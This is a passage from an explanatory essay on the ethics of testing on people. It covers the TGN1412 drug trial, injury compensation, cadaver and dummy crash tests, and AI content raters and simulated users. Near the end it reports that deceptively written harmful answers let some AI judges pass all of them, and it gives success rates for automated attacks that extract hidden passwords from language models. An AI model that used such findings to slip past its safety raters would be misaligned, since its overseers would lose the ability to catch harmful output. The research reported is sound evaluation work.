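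All six people who received the drug were in intensive care within 16 hours, according to *Ten years after the 'Elephant Man' drug trial* (Matthews and Baker, 2016). *UK clinical trial disaster* describes inflammation, vomiting, severe pain and swollen heads, and reports that one man was still in hospital at the end of May. The worst affected faced losing fingers and toes.

The men had accepted a risk that the researchers had badly underestimated. An expert group under Gordon Duff found that the earlier laboratory and animal studies had met the rules but had not predicted a safe dose for people, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyer for Parexel drug trial victims welcomes Duff report*. A clearer consent form could not have supplied the missing knowledge, and lower pay would not have made the drug safer. Waiting between volunteers could have protected the others, because the reactions began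 almost at once and the staff would have stopped after seeing the first man fall ill. Researchers in the COVID-19 challenge trial took a similar precaution by exposing three people before the next seven.

Leaving the trial could also mean losing the fee. Gulf News' *Scared test volunteer threatened* reports that one of the two men on placebo, who had watched the others fall ill, received a voicemail saying he would not be paid unless he came back for more tests. There may have been a good medical reason for the tests, but Parexel could have paid him first and then asked him to return.

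TeGenero first offered the injured men £5,000 each if they accepted an arbitration scheme. PharmaTimes' *London drug trial victims get compensation* reports that they refused, and that four later received £10,000 each without giving up the right to sue. But Pharmafile's *Company behind Northwick Park trial files for insolvency* reports that all six agreed not to sue TeGenero. TeGenero had insured the trial for only £2 million, about £333,000 per injured man, and then went bankrupt. PharmaTimes' *Window is open for compensation in TGN1412 case* reports that Parexel had still offered the men nothing a year after the trial.

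### Who pays for an injury?

An American volunteer might have had even less to rely on. The Common Rule requires researchers in riskier studies to disclose whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but they don't have to offer either. Undark's *For Volunteers Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net* (2023) traces calls for better protection back to 1973, when the panel that reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study recommended that institutions with federal research money guarantee compensation. Later panels, including a presidential commission in 2011, repeated the advice without success.

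In a 2012 survey of 200 large US research centres, nearly 60% did not guarantee injured subjects any compensation, and those that did rarely offered more than immediate medical care. Drug companies often agree to pay for treatment, but usually not for lost wages. An injured person can sue, but may find it very hard to prove that the study caused the harm.

The University of Washington's scheme shows that guaranteeing compensation for injuries need not be ruinously expensive. It offers up to $250,000 of care at the university's own medical facilities and $10,000 for other costs. Eight people applied in the five years before Undark's report, so even if all had received the maximum, the total would have been about $2.1 million. The number of applicants may be low partly because injured people don't know about the scheme. According to *A python's embrace* (Winters, 2026), claimants must also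 give up the right to sue. Accepting that condition makes sense for someone who needs care quickly and would struggle to prove fault, but less sense for someone with a lifelong disability.

Many other countries require compensation. EU law requires member states to ensure that insurance or a similar arrangement covers people harmed in trials of medicines or medical devices. Brazil and India also guarantee compensation. India publishes a formula that multiplies a base payment by factors for age and risk, then divides the result by 99.37. Younger and healthier participants receive more because they have more to lose.

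The required sums can be much larger than TeGenero's. *Aspin*, the protocol for a Dutch surgical trial, describes cover of €750,000 per person and €5 million for the whole study. On those terms, six badly injured people could have received up to €4.5 million in total. The policy also covers harm that appears up to four years after the study ends, which is useful for studies whose psychological effects might emerge slowly.

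Mandatory insurance can also delay research. Winters followed a trial of hydroxychloroquine for preventing COVID-19, which recruited 4,652 people in 11 countries. Extra insurance policies cost more than £110,000, or about £24 per participant. The delays did more damage than the expense, because insurance held up approval by as much as nine months in some countries while the pandemic continued. A national fund could avoid the need to negotiate insurance separately for every trial.

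The EU's insurance rules would not apply to a robot pendulum test, an uplift study or a chatbot experiment, because these studies don't test a medicine or medical device. National law or an ethics committee may still require insurance, and the Magdeburg institute insured its volunteers.

Moderators and other employees may instead have workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work without proof that the employer was at fault. In exchange, US employees usually give up the right to sue their employer for negligence. The system works best for visible injuries with an obvious cause, such as a wrist broken by a sled. States differ on whether they cover psychological injury without physical injury. Florida generally excludes conditions caused only by stress or fright, with exceptions for first responders. California covers a diagnosed psychiatric injury if events at work were the predominant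 cause, but usually only after six months in the job.

A moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder could have a workers' compensation claim in one state but not in another. An independent contractor who red-teams a chatbot from home usually has no workers' compensation coverage, and if the work doesn't count as research on people, nobody has to tell the contractor that.

The table compares the terms that people in some of these cases had.

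| Case | Form of consent | Exit | Pay | Remedy for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg robot tests | Agreement after a briefing and a week to decide | Release switch during clamping; between blows in impact tests | Not reported | Insurance; no claim paid |
| US Navy sled tests | Volunteering for an 18-month posting | Return to other duties | Naval salary | Not reported |
| Facebook moderators, US | Employment contract | Resignation | Wages | Settlement with at least $1,000 each |
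| Sama annotators, Kenya | Employment contract | Refusing tasks, as OpenAI understood it | $1.32–$2 an hour | No payment reported |
| Scale AI contractors | Contract, with content warnings according to Scale | Opting out, according to Scale | Not reported | Lawsuit; no payment reported |
| Massachusetts uplift trial | Written consent | Any time, keeping pay already earned | Hourly, with a completion bonus | Not reported |
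| Los Alamos uplift pilot | Written consent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reddit persuasion experiment | None | None, since users did not know | None | An apology |
| TGN1412 | Consent before a single dose | None after the injection | £2,000 | £10,000 interim payments to at least four men |

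## What can stand in for a person?

Researchers can sometimes avoid injuring people by using a substitute, such as a dummy, a donated body, a computer model or an automated rater, in place of a living person. A substitute is good enough if someone has shown that it responds as a person would in the respect that matters to the test. A 75 kg sandbag can stand in for a driver when engineers want to know whether a seat will stay bolted to the floor, but not when they want to know what happens to the driver's neck.

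Researchers usually need data from people to show that a substitute works. Engineers call a dummy's likeness to a human body its biofidelity, and they can judge it only by comparing the dummy's measurements with those from people. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), researchers have run dummies and donated bodies through sled tests that match those the US Navy once ran on sailors. All those sailors were men, so the researchers also need women's bodies to learn how a small woman's head and neck would move. Substitutes therefore rarely remove the need to test people, but they let researchers use one group's measurements for decades.

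Tests can remain in official use without good evidence that they predict injuries. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping a test of how side air bags affect people sitting too close to them. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), the agency said that the test had shown no correlation with injuries in real crashes and that its results were hard to reproduce.

### Donated bodies

A donated body has real bones, ligaments and organs. Researchers can load it until something breaks, then find the damage by autopsy. *Injury to Unembalmed Belted Cadavers in Simulated Collisions* (1975) describes tests that simulated crashes into a barrier at 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour. The bodies suffered serious injury, the third level of a standard injury scale, at about 34.5 miles per hour. Their injuries were the same kinds that doctors see in crash survivors, but worse than living people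 suffer in equally severe crashes. The injuries also varied widely with the dead person's age and condition.

A designer who relies on such results will usually overestimate the danger to a living driver. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but it can still cause mistakes. For example, loosening a seat belt to protect fragile ribs may let a younger driver's head travel further towards the steering wheel.

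Dead bodies have no muscle tone. In The Engineer's *Dummy run*, the British researcher David Hynd explains that his team gets weights and proportions from dead bodies but needs volunteers to learn how muscles respond. The volunteers undergo rear-end collisions at no more than about 9 km/h. A body also can't report pain or show the confusion that follows a concussion. According to Jalopnik's *How Dead Bodies Save Lives Every Day On The Road*, researchers have to prepare rigid muscles before a test and can't reuse a body after a crash.

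Tests on cadavers can reveal injuries that dummies aren't designed to detect. Lopez-Valdes, Mascareñas Brito and colleagues (2024), in *The ethics, applications, and contributions of cadaver testing in injury prevention research*, reviewed work on air bags and found that cadaver tests had been crucial for revealing such injuries. They conclude that cadavers will remain indispensable until scientists understand how much damage human tissue tolerates and can build fully lifelike substitutes.

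The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Albert King and colleagues at Wayne State University, where researchers had been testing bodies for decades. In *Humanitarian Benefits of Cadaver Research on Injury Prevention* (1995), they used published data to estimate how many bodies researchers had used over 30 years, and compared that number with the lives saved by the resulting safety improvements. They concluded that each body had saved more than 60 lives. APS News' *October 21, 1914* (2011) attributes to the same article figures of about 8,500 lives saved a year and nearly 300 for each body. The two figures per body must come from different ways of counting.

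Both figures overstate what tests on bodies achieved, because belts and air bags also depended on engineers, dummies, and laws that made people use them. King also had a professional interest in the answer. But even if tests on bodies account for only 1% of the lives saved, the lower figure still comes to 0.6 lives per body, and no living person had to risk injury. Objections to this research therefore have to concern the dead and their families rather than its benefits.

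### Children's bodies at Heidelberg

In November 1993, German newspapers reported that Heidelberg University had been using human bodies in crash tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Auto Safety Crash Testing Ignites Furor* (1993) reports that the university admitted using more than 200 bodies since 1972, including those of at least six children. Fedarko's *Bodies of Evidence* (1993) puts the number of children at eight. The researchers had bandaged the faces of the dead to avoid looking into their eyes after the crash.

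The institute's director, Rainer Mattern, said that parents had given permission in every case and that the last test on a child's body took place in 1989. The state government demanded proof. Stars and Stripes (1993) reported that the city's chief prosecutor had begun investigating whether the researchers had obtained proper permission and whether they had violated the dignity of the dead.

The university also said it had never kept the tests secret. *Zerreissprobe simulierte Autounfälle mit Leichen* (1973), an article in the German motoring magazine *Gute Fahrt*, had described them 20 years earlier. It also included the main scientific argument for the tests, that bodies and dummies gave different results, especially for internal injuries. But the article is no evidence that a particular family knew what would happen to a relative's body.

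Germany's largest motoring club, ADAC, said that researchers should use dummies instead of children's bodies, but engineers need to know how a child's body responds before they can build a dummy that imitates it. According to Fedarko, parents were appalled when researchers first asked to use their children's bodies, but almost all agreed once they learned that the data were vital for building dummies. Their agreement should count for a great deal, though it would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the research had asked them, since newly bereaved parents may find it hard to refuse a doctor.

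George Parker, a senior NHTSA official, saw no ethical problem with the American tests because people had donated the bodies to science. He added that US researchers never used children's bodies. But The Independent's *Row over car test corpses* reports that the US government had funded some of Heidelberg's research, though not necessarily its tests on children's bodies.

Designers of child dummies now have to work without volunteers or bodies. Marianne Hynd, who designs them in Britain, told The Engineer that her team starts with a hospital's or coroner's report on a child hurt in a real crash. The team buys the same models of car, puts a dummy where the child sat and repeats the collision. If the damage to the cars matches, the forces on the dummy show roughly what caused the child's injuries. Each reconstruction takes about six months, and only about half succeed. Hynd would like 100 or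 more data points, which would take a team working on one crash at a time about 100 years.

Refusing to use children's bodies therefore disadvantages living children, who ride in seats that engineers understand less well. A society may still reasonably decide that some uses of a dead child are wrong, even with the parents' permission. But the people who make that decision should compare the tests with the slower and less certain method that replaces them rather than with a perfect dummy.

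### Who can consent for the dead?

The Common Rule covers only living people, so it does not apply to research on dead bodies. Lopez-Valdes and colleagues found no legal framework specifically for using dead bodies in injury research, although many countries regulate research on living people and tissue. Laboratories told them that independent boards customarily review the method and ask whether a dummy or computer model would do instead. The researchers recommend requiring approval from such a board and informed consent from the donor or the next of kin.

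The difference between donors and relatives matters more than this wording suggests. A donor can ask questions before deciding, but a relative has to guess what the dead person would have wanted, often within days of the death. Consent to "medical science" is also vague. Someone who pictured students learning anatomy might have refused to be used in a crash test, so a donation form should mention destructive testing and let people exclude it.

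Fox News' *Austrians Used Corpses to Study Car Crashes* reports that the Technical University of Graz used 21 bodies between 1994 and 2003 to simulate rear-end collisions at up to 9 miles per hour. A university spokesperson told the Mail & Guardian that the tests had not damaged the bodies. The ethics commission at the medical university that supplied the bodies saw nothing wrong with the tests, provided that the families had approved, but nobody was sure that they had.

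### Animals and dummies

Unlike a donated body, a living animal has working muscles, bleeds and can lose consciousness. APS News explains that crash researchers favoured pigs because pigs can sit in a car and their internal structure resembles a person's. But animals differ from people in size and shape, so scientists need a way to convert an animal's injuries into their human equivalents. The Navy's researchers never had a validated conversion for their monkeys. Using animals also does not remove the harm, since they may suffer and cannot consent.

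A dummy can't suffer, and it gives nearly the same readings each time a test is repeated, so engineers can easily use dummies to compare two seats. Comparing them with two bodies is harder because differences between the bodies could also affect the results. But a dummy records only what its sensors measure, such as the force on its neck or the compression of its chest. Engineers need an injury criterion, a formula based mostly on tests of bodies, to convert those readings into a chance of injury.

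Researchers often use matched tests, in which a cadaver and a dummy undergo the same impact, to work out how the dummy's readings relate to injury risk. Suppose three of ten cadavers break ribs in a crash that compresses the dummy's chest by 40 millimetres. A reading of 40 millimetres then corresponds to roughly a 30% risk of broken ribs for people like those ten. Every later risk estimate from the dummy therefore depends on whose bodies the researchers used.

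### Women and crash dummies

For decades the standard adult dummy represented an average man. Manufacturers made the small female dummy mainly by scaling down the male one, although women's pelvises and rib cages also differ in shape from men's.

Linder, Kullgren and Svensson tested whether a dummy's sex matters in whiplash tests in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (2026). They used seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, which had protected men and women differently in real crashes. At 16 km/h, average-sized female and male dummies moved noticeably differently, and engineers could not have predicted one's response from the other's. Two seats are too few to show how often relying on a male dummy would mislead designers. Comparing dummy results with real injuries is still the right kind of check, and the researchers describe their comparison as the first published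 one to use average dummies of both sexes.

US crash data suggest that the problem has shrunk for deaths more than for injuries. NHTSA estimates that women in the front seats were 18.3% more likely than men to die in similar crashes in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009. For 2010 to 2020 the gap was 6.3%, and NHTSA puts it at 2.9% for the newest of those vehicles, from 2015 onwards. Engineers achieved this with the older dummies, so even a crude substitute can help people it resembles poorly. But women's risk of at least a moderate injury in a frontal crash was still 46% higher than men's, and their risk of a foot or ankle injury was 128% higher. (Strictly, these figures compare odds, which exaggerates the difference in risk when an injury is common.)

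NHTSA has spent more than a decade developing a better small female dummy for frontal crashes, the THOR-05F. Its chest parts and sensors broke in early back-seat tests at 56 km/h. After a redesign, the agency analysed more than 570 tests and found no problem with its consistency. The agency released the design in November 2025, according to *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers can therefore buy a dummy that moves more like a small woman, but researchers are still developing the injury criteria needed to interpret its readings from the neck to the ankle.

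The matching dummy for side impacts is further behind. Its chest was not lifelike enough, and its pelvic bones did not stay inside the artificial flesh. The first redesign broke, but the second did well in computer simulations, and the manufacturer was making the parts when NHTSA reported to Congress in 2026.

NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gave 2027 or 2028 as the expected date for the frontal dummy to enter official tests of new cars. NHTSA's August proposal would delay its updated crash ratings by two years, which may also delay the dummy's introduction. Both dummies represent women smaller than about 95% of women. The agency is still gathering data to help it decide whether it needs a dummy of average female size.

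### Computer bodies and robot gauges

A computer model can represent many more kinds of people than a dummy can. Engineers divide a virtual body into small elements, give each the stiffness and strength of bone, muscle or organ, and calculate how they deform in a crash. To test a heavier or older driver, they change the model instead of building a new dummy. NHTSA (2024) suggests that such models may be the best tool for some studies of differences in sex, size and age.

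Virtual models are so flexible that engineers can easily create a person for whom they have no real measurements. NHTSA is therefore collecting data from the bodies of women over 70 and women with obesity to check models of these groups. It is also supporting work on a model of an average woman, but that model is not yet fully validated.

Researchers now test fewer cadavers than they used to. King told Jalopnik's *How A Cadaver Made Your Car Safer* that Wayne State had gone from about one cadaver test a month to a few a year at most. According to the article, the main reason is that little room is left to improve safety inside the car, but it also quotes someone at a company where most of the work is digital. carhs (2024) notes that Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars, relied entirely on physical dummies until recently. Engineers could sensibly simulate crashes for many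 people and speeds, then run a few physical tests where the model predicts the worst results. If a physical result differs from the prediction, they should also distrust the model's other predictions.

Robot makers use a simpler substitute, a force gauge containing a spring as stiff as the relevant part of the body and a pad that imitates soft tissue. To check a robot that works near people, an engineer lets it press or strike the gauge, which records the force. A pressure-sensitive film shows how the force is distributed. The gauge can't measure pain, so the engineer compares the readings with limits that researchers derived from volunteers' pain.

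An accurate gauge can't correct a bad limit. Suppose a robot clamps the forearm muscle with a pressure of 100 N/cm². It passes under the current limit of 190, which came from the Mainz volunteers, but fails badly under the 60 that the Magdeburg team measured. Another careful study with volunteers might settle the disagreement.

### Machines that read and write abuse

Companies use three kinds of software to reduce how much disturbing material people see. A classifier is a model trained to sort text or images into categories such as "threat" or "harmless". An AI rater is a general-purpose model that applies written instructions to each item, so its owner can change the rules without retraining it. In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks on another, and a classifier or AI rater picks out the replies that count as failures.

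Like crash-test dummies, AI filters and raters depend on people's earlier exposure to harm. Annotators at Sama read descriptions of abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. An AI rater needs fewer new labels, but somebody still has to read enough disturbing items to check its judgements.

High agreement with people is weak evidence that an automated rater can replace them. If 2% of items are harmful, a rater that calls everything harmless agrees with a perfect human judge 98% of the time. The share of harmful items the rater misses is a better measure, but it can change with the material. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's answers could raise this share by up to 24 percentage points for an AI judge. When harmful answers were written to deceive the judges, some judges could pass all of them. A company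 that validates a rater on ordinary conversations therefore learns little about how the rater will handle an attacker.

People also disagree about what is abusive, partly because a remark may hurt one group more than another. If a company trains its automated rater to match the majority, the rater may consistently miss abuse that the majority misses. Checking how well it agrees with each group of human raters would reveal this, but requires more people to read the material.

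*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual attacks by 1,674 people who attempted 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only about 5% of the participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled to begin with, so the gap does not measure the effect of automation alone. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

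The puzzles also had definite solutions, such as extracting a hidden password, whereas a red-teamer looking for harmful advice first has to realise that a reply could hurt someone. Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming still depends largely on people because harm varies with context and testers draw on their own experience and identity to anticipate it. For example, a tester who has been stalked may notice that harmless-looking advice on finding an old friend would help a stalker. A machine can then produce a thousand variations of the request, which spares the tester the most repetitive part of the role-play. If guilt comes partly from inventing the attacks, reducing the role-play could matter more than reducing the number of replies testers read.

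### A rater that misses 5%

Suppose a company has 100,000 items to check, of which 2,000 are harmful. An AI rater misses 5% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 1,900 harmful items and 2,940 harmless ones, and misses 100 harmful items. Suppose also that human reviewers miss 5% of the harmful items they read but never remove a harmless one. The company can use human reviewers alone, the rater alone, or human reviewers who check what the rater flags.

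| | People read everything | People read flagged items | Rater decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items people read | 100,000 | 4,840 | 0 |
| Harmful items people read | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Harmful items that get through | 100 | 195 | 100 |
| Harmless items removed | 0 | 0 | 2,940 |

If people check only the items that an automated rater flags, they read 95% fewer items but see only 5% fewer harmful ones. Nearly twice as many harmful items get through, because an item escapes if either the rater or the reviewer misses it. The benefit is that reviewers keep the 2,940 harmless items that the rater would have removed.

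The effect on each worker depends on what the company does with the time it saves. Harmful items made up 2% of the original queue but make up 39% of the flagged one. A reviewer who keeps the same hours and speed would see nearly 20 times as many harmful items an hour. If the company dismisses most of its reviewers, total exposure hardly falls and a few people bear nearly all of it. Keeping the same staff and giving each person a short daily session would spread the exposure, but would save the company less money.

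Automation reduces exposure if an automated rater handles the clearest cases without human review. If it could safely handle 1,500 of the 1,900 harmful items it flags, people would see only the 400 ambiguous ones, such as a threat that may be a joke or a survivor's account that resembles a fantasy of abuse. These items take longer to read and leave more room for self-doubt, though they aren't always the most graphic. Reviewers who get only difficult cases should therefore have a lower limit on the number of items they review.

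The average also doesn't show where the misses are concentrated. A rater that misses 3% of harmful items in English and 43% of those in other languages still misses 5% overall if 95% of the harmful items are in English. Random checks are a slow way to find such a gap. Only about one in 950 of the 95,160 items that the rater passed is harmful, so somebody who checks 1,000 of them will typically find one. The company can search more efficiently by concentrating checks on languages and topics where it has reason to suspect trouble, and by comparing the rater's decisions with users' complaints.

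### Simulated users

Researchers can also replace the person talking to a chatbot with a language model instructed to play, say, a lonely teenager or a man in a suicidal crisis. People or an AI rater then assess the chatbot's replies. Researchers can repeat the conversation thousands of times without endangering anyone. It would be wrong to test a chatbot on people in crisis without first running such simulations.

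A test with simulated users can show whether a chatbot encourages suicide or fails to suggest help. It can't show whether the chatbot's reply would make someone feel better, because a simulated user that reports feeling calmer has only produced text. The same limit applies to tests of manipulation, since a model that says it has changed its mind had no belief of its own to change. Simulated users may also be too easy to understand. A real person in distress may hint at it, joke about it or change the subject, while a model told to play one may describe its symptoms clearly.

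Bo and colleagues point out that simulations and fixed tests are more common in AI safety research than studies with people. Six of the 17 researchers they interviewed, including three with technical backgrounds, doubted that computational methods capture what harm to people means in practice. One mocked the field's attachment to scales from 0 to 100. The researchers who agreed to an interview were probably more sympathetic to research with people than most of their peers.

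Their concern has a precedent in research on explainable AI. Developers built tools that show how a model reached its answer, assuming the tools would help people make better decisions. When researchers tested such tools on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the model and make worse decisions.

A medical trial compared simulated users with real ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible causes and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three AI models, while a comparison group used any source they preferred. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. When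 the researchers replaced the people with simulated patients, the results did not predict the failures seen with real ones.

Newer models may be better at drawing out what a user forgets to mention, so the size of the gap could have changed. The trial still shows that a simulation can look plausible but miss the part of the interaction that goes wrong. Benchmarks used in place of uplift trials carry the same risk, since models that scored well on written biology tests did not help the Massachusetts novices complete the core laboratory tasks more often.

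Researchers could check simulated users against experiments already run on people. The UK trial of emotional reliance, for instance, found that warmer versions of a chatbot left people sadder at the end of each week. A team could test simulated users on the same versions and see whether the simulation predicts that result. If it doesn't, the team has no basis for using it to declare the next chatbot safe. An accurate simulation could help decide which versions are worth testing on people, though its makers would need to check it again as chatbots and their users change.
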